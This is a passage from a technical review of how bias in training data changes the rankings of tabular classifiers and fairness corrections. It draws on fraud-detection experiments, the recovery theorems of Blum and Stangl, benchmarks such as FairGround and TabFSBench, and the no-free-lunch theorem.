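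The team trained LightGBM with 100 hyperparameter settings on every dataset, and measured the TPR at a 5% FPR and the ratio of the groups' FPRs. On the base dataset, the models that caught the most fraud had a ratio of about 0.3, which means they rejected honest older applicants more than three times as often as honest younger ones. Many models were fairer on variant I, where the groups' fraud rates are equal, but their fairness also varied more. The ratios on variant II were similar to those on the base dataset, which surprised the team because the groups' fraud rates differ much more on variant II.

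Models caught less fraud on variant IV than on variant II. The drop from variant III to variant V was much larger, and fairness did not improve. The five settings that caught the most fraud on the base dataset were not necessarily the best on the others, especially on variants IV and V, where several other settings combined performance and fairness better.

An invented example shows how a change in prevalence can reorder two classifiers. Classifier U has learned that older applicants are riskier, and classifier W ignores age. The groups are equal in size, and both classifiers refuse 5% of honest applicants overall:

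| | U | W |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, older | 8% | 5% |
| FPR, younger | 2% | 5% |
| TPR, older | 70% | 55% |
| TPR, younger | 30% | 55% |
| Overall TPR at variant II's fraud rates | 63% | 55% |
| Overall TPR at variant IV's test fraud rates | 50% | 55% |

If fraudsters and honest people in each group keep the same features, the error rates within each group stay the same and only the mix of fraudsters changes. At variant II's rates, 83% of fraudsters are in the older group, where U catches most fraud, but at variant IV's test rates only half are. This shift alone lowers U's TPR by 13 points. Neither U nor W dominates at variant II's rates, because U catches more fraud and W is fairer, but W dominates U at variant IV's test rates.

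The reordering in the experiment is harder to interpret. All 100 models were LightGBM, so the result compares settings of one learner and can't show whether, say, a random forest would overtake a neural network. Some reordering is also bound to happen by chance when the top five of 100 models on one test set are evaluated on another. With a few thousand frauds in the test months, a TPR near 50% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and the best settings may differ by less than that. The paper plots the reordering but doesn't report how strongly the rankings on two datasets agree.

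*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) uses this suite to compare an ordinary neural network with several transformers, a more elaborate kind of network, and finds that fairness differs substantially between them. It uses only the suite's base dataset, so its results don't show which of them would cope best with a change in bias.

### Features that fraudsters learn to defeat

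Variant V imitates fraudsters who find out what gives them away and change it, as Jesus and colleagues explain. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, by Pombal and colleagues, reports an experiment on the same behaviour, again using the real bank records with an invented protected attribute. Group sizes and fraud rates were equal. Two added features made fraud easier to detect in one group during the training months, but by the test months that group's fraudsters had adapted and the features were useless.

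The team trained 50 LightGBM models and compared this case with two others. In one, the fraudsters never adapted, as a bank implicitly assumes when it tests on old records. In the other, the two features never existed.

When fraudsters adapted, the best models became less effective, as expected, but also less fair, which surprised the researchers. Ideally, once the two easy features became useless, these models would have done about as well as models trained without them. They did worse because they had relied mostly on those two features and had failed to learn some of the useful patterns in the others. The models that looked best assuming fraudsters wouldn't adapt were neither the best nor the fairest after they did.

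A bank could therefore do better with a learner that spreads its reliance over many features, even if that learner catches slightly less fraud on old records. Random forests might have an advantage because they exclude most features at each split, which forces some trees to use weaker ones. A strong penalty on large weights might also make logistic regression spread its reliance over more features. Both suggestions are conjecture, since the team tested only LightGBM.

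### Refusals that become fraud labels

The same paper has a second experiment, on selective labels. Pombal and colleagues trained a classifier on three months of records, used the fourth month (the validation month) to choose its settings and threshold, and tested it on the fifth. They did this for four rounds, moving everything forward by a month each time. After each round, they labeled as fraudsters everyone the classifier had refused. The next classifier learned from these labels, and the month that the previous classifier had screened became the new validation month.

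A simplified calculation shows why this goes wrong. Suppose that 10,000 honest people apply every month and the first classifier refuses 500 of them, an FPR of 5%. The bank records those 500 as fraudsters, which leaves 9,500 people who count as honest. It then sets the next threshold to refuse 5% of the 9,500. If the new classifier ranks applicants much as the old one did, it refuses people like the original 500 and another 475 who score just below them:

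| Round | FPR according to the bank's validation records | Real FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 5% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 5% | 18.5% |

In the experiment, the older group's real false positive rate reached about 30%. The paper contrasts this with 8%, but its wording leaves unclear whether that was the rate the bank believed it had or the real rate in the first round. The gap between the groups also grew, and the bank would not have known.

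Even with a separate threshold for each group, set to equalize false positive rates (FPRs) on the validation records, the groups' real FPRs tended to drift apart as wrong labels built up. Discarding the oldest training records, which many companies do to save storage, seemed to bring the believed and real FPRs closer together but widened the gap between the groups.

The feedback also biases the choice of model. In each round, the team tried 50 LightGBM settings and kept the one that scored best on the validation records. A model scores better on those records if it refuses the same honest people as its predecessor, just as model 2 scores better on the records in the 100-applicant example. The paper doesn't report which setting would have scored best on the true labels, so we don't know how often the feedback changed the choice.

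Leaving refused applicants out of the test data avoids the false labels but changes the population. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that a measure based only on accepted people misses any disparity among the rejected. The paper considers predicting the missing labels with a second model, although that model would make its own errors. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) says that analysts should at least measure fairness on the population where they deploy the model, and that even this may be too narrow. Few women may apply to a company known for rejecting them, and comparing its hires with its applicants could then make the company look fair.

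### A reversed feature

In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) compared five learners under two kinds of change. The learners were logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and two versions of TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. The researchers left one version of TabPFN unmodified and fine-tuned the other (trained it further) on each dataset. The four datasets were Heart (heart disease), Bank (bank customers), Law (law students) and Adult (census income).

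In the first test they added an artificial feature that was a good guide in training and a bad one afterwards. During training it averaged 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones. In the test data it averaged −1 for positives and still 0 for negatives. The feature had no direct connection with the protected attributes. These are the results for two of the datasets, averaged over five runs and over the protected attributes:

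| Learner | Heart, accuracy | Heart, demographic parity gap | Heart, equalized odds gap | Law, accuracy | Law, demographic parity gap | Law, equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Neural network | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| TabPFN | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
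| TabPFN, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

On the Heart dataset, logistic regression did no better than chance but had the smallest demographic parity gap, probably because it relied heavily on the artificial feature. The true positives in the test data had the lowest values of that feature, so the model probably predicted "negative" for nearly everyone. A classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone has no gap between groups by either demographic parity or equalized odds.

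The results on Law are more extreme. Four of the five learners predicted correctly for only one person in five. The fifth, the random forest, was far more accurate but looked the least fair because it had the largest gap. An organisation that chose the learner with the smallest gap would therefore have chosen one of the four inaccurate ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN is robust to misleading features of this kind. The Heart results support this conclusion, and both versions of TabPFN also did best on Bank, with 97% accuracy. But on Law, both were among the learners that collapsed. On Adult, accuracies ranged only from 74% to 77%.

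### Selective sampling

For the second test, the researchers made some people less likely to appear in the training data. They removed 70% of the cases in a chosen subgroup, such as women with high cholesterol in Heart, women with long working hours in Adult, and minority students with high admission test scores in Law. They trained each learner on 500 of the remaining cases, and also on a random sample of the same size from the full data. The table gives the equalized odds gap after training on the random sample, followed by the gap after training on the selective one:

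| Learner | Heart | Bank | Law | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.43 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 0.27 | 0.25 → 0.37 |
| Random forest | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.50 → 0.39 | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| Neural network | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.46 → 0.35 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| TabPFN | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.49 → 0.18 | 0.49 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.34 |
| TabPFN, fine-tuned | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.34 |

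With selective samples, a different learner had the smallest gap on each dataset: TabPFN on Heart, fine-tuned TabPFN on Bank, the random forest on Law and the neural network on Adult. The paper's text says the two TabPFN versions had the lowest gaps on Law, but its table shows smaller gaps for the random forest and logistic regression.

Selective sampling also changed the ranking of learners within some datasets. On Bank, logistic regression had the smallest gap with the random sample but the third smallest with the selective one. On Adult, it fell from joint first to last. On Heart and Law, the same learner ranked first with both samples. Selective sampling reduced the gap for all five learners on Bank and Law but increased it for all five on Adult.

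The random forest's ranking reverses between the two tests, as it did in the fraud experiment. On the Law dataset, the forest had the smallest equalized odds gap of the five learners under selective sampling and the largest with the reversed feature. The other four probably had small gaps with the reversed feature only because they gave almost everyone the same answer, so the comparison is imperfect.

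The accuracy results were more consistent. Under selective sampling, the TabPFN versions were the most accurate, or tied for it, on three of the four datasets, and were a point behind the neural network on the fourth, Adult. Their fairness was less predictable. This fits the averages Kenfack and colleagues found over 120 tasks, where tabular foundation models were the most accurate but had the largest demographic parity gaps.

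The table doesn't show how much the results varied between the five runs, and all the results on Adult fell between 0.32 and 0.37. The paper lists the Heart dataset as having 303 rows, so a training sample of 500 must either repeat rows or come from a larger version of the data. If the same rows were in both the training and test data, learners that can memorise cases would look better than they are.

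### Missing features and other shifts

A feature can also disappear altogether, for instance because a supplier stops providing it. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, tested this on twelve datasets, four of them with two classes. They trained 24 models on all the features and then removed some from the test data. In place of each missing value they put the feature's average in the training data, or its most common value if it was a category. These are some of the ranks on the two-class tasks, where 1 is the most accurate of the 24:

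| Share of features removed | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost | Neural network (MLP) | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 7 |
| 20% | 13 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 40% | 23 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 60% | 23 | 22 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 80% | 24 | 22 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

XGBoost fell from third place to last. With 40% of the features missing, it had lost 22% of its original accuracy, while the neural network had lost 6%. The neural network rose from 13th place to 7th only because it lost accuracy more slowly than the models above it. The model that ranked first on complete data, a network that classifies cases by their similarity to training cases, ranked last once 40% of the features were missing.

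CatBoost also uses gradient-boosted trees but stayed near the top, so boosting alone can't explain XGBoost's fall. The shape of the trees may explain the difference. CatBoost normally applies the same test across a whole level of a tree, whereas XGBoost can choose a different test in each branch. In XGBoost, a filled-in value may therefore send a case down a branch meant for a very different kind of case. Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

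The benchmark measures performance, not fairness, and the features were missing for everyone. If a feature were missing mainly for one group, such as credit history for recent immigrants, that group would probably bear most of the loss in performance. The choice between XGBoost and CatBoost might then affect fairness as well as accuracy, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

Rankings appear more stable in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023). The study trained 19 kinds of model on 15 real tasks and tested each one on people like those in the training data and on a different population, such as patients of another race or students at other schools. Accuracy on the two populations had a correlation of 0.81. No model consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, although XGBoost and LightGBM had done so badly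 when features went missing. Models lost more accuracy where the share of positive labels had changed more, which fits the drop between variants II and IV of the bank data.

The correlation of 0.81 is weaker evidence for stable rankings than it looks, because it pools all the tasks. For example, one model might have accuracies of 90% and 70% on two tasks before a shift and 85% and 65% after it, while another has 89% and 69% before and 86% and 66% after. The models change places on both tasks, yet the correlation across the four pairs of results is above 0.99 because one task is much easier than the other. Testing whether the best learner stays the best requires comparing the rankings within each task. Gardner and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so their results cannot show whether the fairest learner stays the fairest.

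## Rankings of methods designed to correct unfairness

Almost all the learners compared so far were fairness-blind. The ranking of corrections for unfairness might also depend on the bias in the data. An organisation that adds a correction to make its choice of learner matter less could therefore still face rank reversals when choosing among the many corrections available.

### How the main corrections work

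Reweighing changes how much each training row counts. In the notation used earlier, a row with label Y in group Z gets the weight

weight = P[Y] × P[Z] / P[Y, Z]

Suppose a bank has 10,000 applications from each of two age groups, with 200 recorded frauds among older applicants and 100 among younger ones. If fraud were unrelated to age, each group would have 150. Reweighing gives the older group's frauds a weight of 150/200 = 0.75 and the younger group's a weight of 150/100 = 1.5, while honest applications keep weights close to 1. Both groups then have a weighted fraud rate of 1.5%. Adaptive reweighing trains a classifier, measures how unfair it is, adjusts the weights and repeats.

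Exponentiated gradient treats fairness as a constraint. It trains an ordinary learner, checks which group's rates violate the constraint, increases the penalty for that violation and retrains the learner. After many rounds it has a collection of classifiers and picks one at random, with set probabilities, for each decision. A simpler version called grid search tries a fixed list of penalties and keeps a single classifier.

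Adversarial debiasing trains two models together. One predicts the outcome, and the other (the adversary) predicts the person's group from the first model's output. Training penalises the first model whenever the adversary is correct.

Learned fair representations describe each person by how closely they resemble a small set of typical cases. The method chooses these cases so that both groups resemble each of them equally on average and the description still helps to predict the outcome. The classifier uses this description instead of the original features.

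Group-specific thresholding does not change the model but applies a different cut-off to each group, sometimes choosing randomly between two cut-offs to make the groups' rates exactly equal. Some researchers argue that nothing more is needed if the underlying model is as accurate as possible.

### When a fairness constraint undoes the bias

A fairness constraint usually makes a classifier somewhat less accurate, but it can make it more accurate if the training data are biased. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a positive label is a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. The best possible classifier, h*, accepts the same share of people in an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Each person's true label differs from h*'s prediction with probability η, which is below 1/2 and the same for everyone.

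The bias affects only the disadvantaged group's training data. Each positive case stays in the data with probability β₊ and each negative case with probability β₋. Each remaining positive case is then relabelled as negative with probability ν. The disadvantaged group's share of the population is r.

The theorem concerns a learner with unlimited data that looks for the most accurate classifier on the biased data, subject to equality of opportunity on those same data. It finds h* if

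(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If the first expression is negative, the learner does better on the biased data by rejecting everyone, and if the second is negative, by accepting everyone. Both expressions are positive for any amount of bias of these kinds when the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3.

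An invented example shows why the constraint helps. In it, η is 1/3 and the disadvantaged group has 1,800 people. h* accepts 600 positives and 300 negatives, and rejects 300 positives and 600 negatives. Removing two-thirds of the positives from the data leaves 200 positives and 300 negatives among the people h* would accept, so an unconstrained learner rejects the whole group.

On the biased data, h* still has a TPR of two-thirds (200 of 300) in the disadvantaged group, because the missing positives were removed at random. This matches its TPR in the advantaged group, so h* satisfies equality of opportunity. A classifier that rejects the whole disadvantaged group has a TPR of zero for that group, so to satisfy equality of opportunity it would have to reject the whole advantaged group too. If the advantaged group has 5,400 people, rejecting everybody avoids 100 apparent errors in the disadvantaged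 group but adds 900 in the advantaged one.

Blum and Stangl also asked which other corrections recover h*. Their reweighting, a close relative of reweighing, gives the disadvantaged group's positives extra weight until its share of positives matches the other group's:

| Correction | Missing positives | Relabelled positives | Missing cases and relabelled positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | Yes, if the conditions hold | Yes, if the conditions hold | Yes, if the conditions hold |
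| Equalized odds | Yes, if the conditions hold | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Equalized odds fails when positives are relabelled as negatives because h* accepts many of the mislabelled people. They count as false positives, so h* appears to break the constraint.

Reweighting can fail when two biases offset each other. Suppose a group has 200 positives and 600 negatives, and the data omit 400 of the negatives and relabel 100 of the positives as negative. The data then show 100 positives among 400 people, which is 25%, the same as the true rate. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, even though half the true positives have the wrong label.

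The table implies that the ranking of equality of opportunity and reweighting depends on the bias, even with unlimited data. If positives are missing from a large disadvantaged group with noisy labels (for example r = 0.7, η = 0.4 and β₊ = 0.1, with no other bias), the first expression is about −0.18, so equality of opportunity fails, but reweighting still works. When both biases are present and the disadvantaged group is small, equality of opportunity can succeed where reweighting fails.

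In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They extended the recovery result to cases where η varies from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit that is less than 1/2. They also derived the exact conditions under which demographic parity succeeds, for which Blum and Stangl had given only an example of failure.

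The theorem's assumptions rule out much of what caused reversals in the fraud experiment. Without the bias added to the training data, the groups have equal shares of positives and h* is equally accurate in both, so there is no real prevalence disparity or separability disparity. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal prevalence by pointing to offences that are about equally common in different groups but lead to very different arrest rates. In the bank's data, however, fraud does seem to be more common in applications under older people's names. When prevalence differs, the best classifier will usually have unequal TPRs, which equality of opportunity forbids.

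### Corrections tested under 110 bias settings

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, used this model in an experiment on four real datasets (census income, bank marketing, COMPAS and German credit) and a synthetic one. They changed only the training data. In 100 settings, they kept between 10% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positives and, independently, between 10% and 100% of its negatives. In ten more, they relabelled between 0% and 90% of the group's positives as negatives. They ran nine corrections five times in each setting.

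Many of the corrected classifiers became less fair as the bias increased. The results for the prejudice remover, which penalises a model for predictions that depend on the group, were too far off to fit on the plots. Uncorrected logistic regression trained on the original data was often both fairer and more accurate than corrected classifiers trained on biased data. When it was also trained on biased data, it was fairly stable and often still fairer than the corrected classifiers.

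Reweighing, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient were stable under all three kinds of bias. The last two also tended to have smaller gaps between groups than plain reweighing. Grid search was very unstable, even though it's closely related to exponentiated gradient. Sharma and colleagues suggest that choosing among classifiers at random, as exponentiated gradient does, may help when the data are biased.

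This is good evidence that a change in bias doesn't always reshuffle everything. A developer who expected missing cases or wrong labels, but didn't know how many, could reasonably have started with one of these three methods. But Sharma and colleagues define stability as a small spread in error and unfairness, which doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. If another method is fairer on the original data but deteriorates enough as bias increases, the stable method will overtake it.

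The biases also suited reweighing, because removing cases at random from one group changes how many rows have each combination of label and group, and reweighing adjusts those counts. Sharma and colleagues never combined missing cases with relabelling, which can make reweighting fail in Blum and Stangl's analysis. They also did not make the features less informative for one group, the change that moved random forests from first to last in the fraud experiment.

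They also proved a guarantee for reweighing when cases are missing. Let α be the size of the smallest combination of label and group divided by the size of the largest. With enough data, reweighing's expected loss on the original population is at most 16/α³ times that of the best classifier, plus a small margin. Even if all four combinations are equally large, so that α = 1, and the best classifier has an error rate of 5%, the theorem guarantees only that reweighing's error rate is at most about 80%, so the experiment is much better evidence for reweighing.

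### Corrections on 44 datasets

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) compared corrections across many datasets instead of adding bias to a few. Their collection, FairGround, has 44 datasets, which they turned into 136 scenarios by varying the protected attribute. They ran seven corrections and an uncorrected logistic regression on every scenario, using five random splits into training and test data, for a total of 5,440 models.

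No method was consistently best. Learned fair representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their positions varied a lot between scenarios. Learned fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial debiasing often improved fairness but greatly reduced performance. Many of the corrections had almost no effect, changing a measure of performance or fairness by 0.01 or less.

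Testing on only a few datasets would have hidden much of the variation in the rankings. Across the whole collection, each of the seven methods had the smallest gap in TPRs on at least one dataset. (The paper calls this measure the equalized odds difference, but its formula includes only TPRs.) On census income, COMPAS and German credit, the three datasets that fairness researchers use most often, three of the seven methods never came first.

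Simson and colleagues then trained random forests to predict how well each correction would work from the properties of the dataset. For every method, the effect on the TPR gap depended on how accurately the other features predicted the protected attribute. This agrees with earlier findings that wrong labels do more damage when a model can identify the affected group. Differences in prevalence were critical for some methods and hardly mattered for others. Adversarial debiasing depended less on how predictable the group was and more on the mix of column types, such as the share of yes-or-no features.

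These importance scores show which properties helped to predict success, but not whether each property makes success more or less likely. The collection also contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests, because ten datasets come from the same American census survey and four are versions of the German credit data.

FairGround found unstable rankings, but it didn't include reweighing or exponentiated gradient, so it doesn't contradict the finding from the experiment with 110 bias settings that those two methods are stable. Both studies tested grid search, which often ranked well in FairGround but was very unstable when Sharma and colleagues biased the training data. In FairGround, the training and test rows came from the same dataset and shared its bias. A developer who chose grid search based on such a test might not notice how badly it performs when the training and test data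 differ in bias.

### Lending policies that learn from their own decisions

Selective labels are a recurring problem for a lender that retrains its model every few months. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a lender over ten quarters and compares five policies, all based on logistic regression. The first policy lends only to people the model approves. Three others also lend to some borderline applicants to learn from the results. One chooses these applicants at random, one by their probability of repayment, and one by whether the prediction's uncertainty is large enough to change the decision.

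The fifth policy, counterfactual utility maximisation, trains the model to maximise profit on the loans it grants plus an estimated value for the loans it refuses. None of the five imposes a fairness constraint.

The policies performed similarly on unbiased data, although the fifth made slightly less profit. As errors in the recorded repayments increased, the fifth became fairer and more profitable than the others, which still performed similarly to one another. Only a little of this label bias was needed to make the fifth policy the most profitable. The differences in profit were small, however, and Lee and colleagues caution that the results vary with the source and size of the bias.

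It is also unclear why the fifth policy worked. The paper defines utility so that refusing someone who would have repaid counts as a loss. But in its training formula, a refused applicant adds more to total utility the more likely the model thinks they are to repay. This encourages the model to be optimistic about people it refuses, which could offset labels that are too pessimistic. If so, the same policy might do badly where the labels are too favourable.

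### Matching a correction to a known bias

If the best correction depends on the bias, a developer could try to identify the bias and then choose a correction designed for it. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested twelve corrections, alone and in combination. It used synthetic medical datasets, each built with one main bias, such as a shortage of positive cases in a small group or a false link between group and outcome. It also used real data to predict which patients with an irregular heartbeat would have a stroke within two years.

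On the synthetic data, corrections generally reduced the disparities they were designed to address. Combinations of corrections produced larger average improvements but modestly reduced performance. On the stroke data, the effects varied widely. Some combinations improved both fairness and predictive performance, while others had no effect or made results worse.

Souligne and colleagues built each synthetic dataset to contain the kind of problem that a particular correction was expected to fix, which makes the results less surprising. They still support the idea that a correction works best on the kind of bias it was designed for. But a developer with real data often can't tell which bias is present, since wrong labels and real group differences can produce identical records. Real data may also contain several biases at once, and the stroke results show that combining corrections is not a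 safe way to handle them.

### Thresholds that help large gaps and harm small ones

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a single correction, group-specific thresholds, in eight evaluations that included criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The base learners were logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, although three of the evaluations left out the forest at the correction stage. Narla counted each combination of learner and evaluation as a pair and grouped the pairs by their demographic parity gap before correction:

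| Gap before correction | Pairs | Effect of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | Improved 9 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | Worsened 3 |

A correction can therefore drop from ahead of the uncorrected model to behind it when the initial gap is small. But four pairs is a very small sample, and a gap near zero can hardly shrink, so almost any change will widen it.

All five failures with large gaps turned into improvements when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on data that the model hadn't been trained on. The second remedy suggests how the base learner could affect the ranking of corrections. A random forest with deep trees nearly memorises its training rows, so its scores for those rows are much closer to 0 and 1 than its scores for new people. Thresholds chosen on the training rows may therefore fail to equalise anything for new people. Logistic regression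 usually scores training and new data more similarly, so the same mistake should do less harm. This explanation is an inference, but Narla did find that the correction's effectiveness varied by model as well as by evaluation.

### Private data and changes of base learner

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tested fairness corrections on synthetic data made with differential privacy, using four datasets, three base learners and a range of privacy levels. Differential privacy adds random noise so that no single person's record can noticeably affect the result, but the noise can also distort patterns in small groups.

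Three methods were the most reliable: reweighing, equalized-odds post-processing (a form of group-specific thresholding) and reject option classification, which changes decisions near the threshold to favour the disadvantaged group. Reweighing consistently made the classifiers fairer but often reduced their performance somewhat. The other two were frequently on or near the Pareto front. Exponentiated gradient kept performance close to that of the uncorrected models but reduced disparities less. It had been one of the best methods when Sharma and colleagues removed cases or changed labels, so its ranking seems to depend on how the data are distorted. Reweighing was reliable in both studies.

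Angelozzi and Arcolezi report that the same three methods were the most reliable across base learners, datasets and privacy levels. Sharma and colleagues found that the same methods remained stable when they replaced logistic regression with a support vector machine. That was an easy test, because both learners were linear and so had the same difficulty with features that matter more in one group than in the other.

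An older study, *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (Jones, Hickey and colleagues, 2020), varied the base learner more thoroughly. It paired seven learners, including logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost and LightGBM, with reweighing and with the disparate impact remover, which adjusts the features so that they reveal less about the group. In some of the study's synthetic datasets, the protected attribute affected the outcome directly, while in others it acted through the other features.

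One study compared 28 combinations of learner and correction by averaging performance and fairness over every possible threshold and strength of correction, then combining the two averages into one score. This avoids favouring whichever method suits a particular threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds that no bank would use. The study found that corrections could make classifiers fairer without much loss of predictive power, and that the simplest learners weren't necessarily the fairest. How well the corrections worked depended on the dataset, including how unfair it was initially and how its features were correlated.

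## What "no algorithm dominates" claims and whether it holds

Researchers often sum up rank reversals by saying that no algorithm dominates. The phrase can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Some pair of learners changes order between two bias conditions | One controlled experiment with a change too large to be chance |
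| No winner | No tested learner is best on both performance and fairness in every condition | For each tested learner, a condition in which another learner beats it on one of the measures |
| Impossibility | No learner, tested or not, could be best on both measures in every condition | A proof, since nobody can test every learner |

The fraud experiment supports the reversal claim, because random forests went from fairest to least fair. But a reversal doesn't imply that no algorithm dominates. Random forests and logistic regression could swap places while a third learner beat both in every condition.

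It is also possible that no algorithm dominates even though the rankings never change. If one learner always catches the most fraud and another always treats the groups most equally, neither is best on both measures. A bank choosing between them would have to weigh fairness against catching fraud, but it wouldn't have to worry that a different bias would change the ranking.

The no-winner claim is also very easy to satisfy. A lottery that refuses 5% of applicants at random catches only 5% of the fraud, but its expected error rates are the same in every group, whatever the bias. If the comparison includes this lottery, no useful learner with a gap between groups can win, because the lottery is fairer. The claim is informative only if the comparison is limited to learners that somebody would deploy.

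Even if no learner dominates all the others, some may not be worth considering. The single decision tree in the fraud experiment caught too little fraud to be competitive. Pombal and colleagues don't report how fair it was, but if it was never fairer than LightGBM, then LightGBM dominated it in every condition. A bank could then drop the tree without knowing which bias its data had.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

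The no-free-lunch theorem is sometimes taken to prove that no learning algorithm can dominate. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares learners by their errors on cases outside the training data. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version for two classes, which applies to the bank as follows.

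Suppose there are m possible kinds of applicant, where m is finite. A learning situation D fixes how common each kind is and how likely each kind is to be fraudulent. A learner A receives a sample S of n labelled applicants drawn from D, with n smaller than m, and returns a classifier A(S). Its off-training-set error, L, is the chance that the classifier is wrong about a new applicant from D whose kind isn't in the sample. For every learner A,

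E[L(A(S))] = 1/2

The average E is over all samples and over all possible situations D, with every situation given equal weight.

A small example, adapted from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, shows why. If the form has three yes-or-no questions, there are eight kinds of applicant. The bank has seen six of them, all honest, and wants to classify the other two. There are four ways to label those two, and the theorem treats all four as equally likely. Whatever a learner predicts, it gets both kinds right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last. Its average error is therefore 1/2, so learning from the six honest kinds is no better than guessing at random.

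The theorem applies to absurd learners too. Cross-validation tests several candidate learners on held-out cases and keeps the best one, while "anti-cross-validation" keeps the worst. Both have the same average error under the theorem.

The equal weighting produces this result. If every labelling of the unseen applicants is equally likely, the applicants already seen carry no information about them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, building on earlier critics, argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert gives no good reason to assume it. In a bank's data, however, warning signs that went with fraud in one month usually go with fraud in the next, and learners do much better than guessing.

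The theorem therefore doesn't establish the no-winner claim for real data. An experiment covers a handful of bias conditions, and one learner could win in all of them without contradicting the theorem if it lost in other situations that banks never encounter. Moreover, all learners tie for best in the average that the theorem uses.

The theorem also covers only error rates, not fairness. A classifier that accepts everybody never has a gap between groups, so some learners do have smaller gaps than others on average. Even for predictive performance, the result depends on the measure, since Wolpert found that learners can differ on average under squared error.

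*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes the equal weighting of problems as a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. Wolpert did not claim that all learners are equally good in practice. How well a learner performs depends on how well it matches the problems people actually give it, and judging that match takes evidence about those problems.

### Whether any learner could win everywhere

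The impossibility claim has better support. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that a weaker statement holds without the equal weighting. Every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. So no learner could be best in every conceivable situation, although a bank will encounter a far narrower range of situations.

The claim also holds for a much narrower range of conditions. In an earlier example, a bank's records looked the same whether 100 of its recorded frauds were real or wrongly labelled. A learner has only the records, so it returns the same classifier in both cases. That classifier can't be flawless in both, but for each case some learner would return a flawless one. So no learner can be best under both correct labels and this kind of label bias.

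This argument doesn't apply to changes that can be detected in the training data. A learner could in principle detect that the features are less informative about one group and adapt. Experiments are needed to determine whether any existing learner adapts well enough to perform best under both a prevalence disparity and a separability disparity.

### Tabular foundation models on 132 tasks

Some experiments come close to finding a winner. Kenfack and colleagues built their 120 census tasks from five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight US states. They also ran the same six fairness-blind learners on 12 tasks from other sources, including COMPAS, German credit and hospital readmissions. The averages for the two sets of tasks were as follows:

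| Learner | Accuracy, 120 census tasks | Equalized odds gap, 120 census tasks | Accuracy, 12 other tasks | Equalized odds gap, 12 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 0.771 | 0.140 | 0.796 | 0.097 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 0.770 | 0.145 | 0.793 | 0.106 |
| Random forest | 0.745 | 0.147 | 0.786 | 0.112 |
| XGBoost | 0.744 | 0.144 | 0.780 | 0.099 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.134 | 0.784 | 0.115 |
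| k-nearest neighbours | 0.716 | 0.139 | 0.732 | 0.078 |

TabICLv2 was the most accurate learner on both sets. On the 12 other tasks it dominated every learner except k-nearest neighbours, which was more than 6 percentage points less accurate. A developer who ruled out k-nearest neighbours for that reason would have been left with only TabICLv2.

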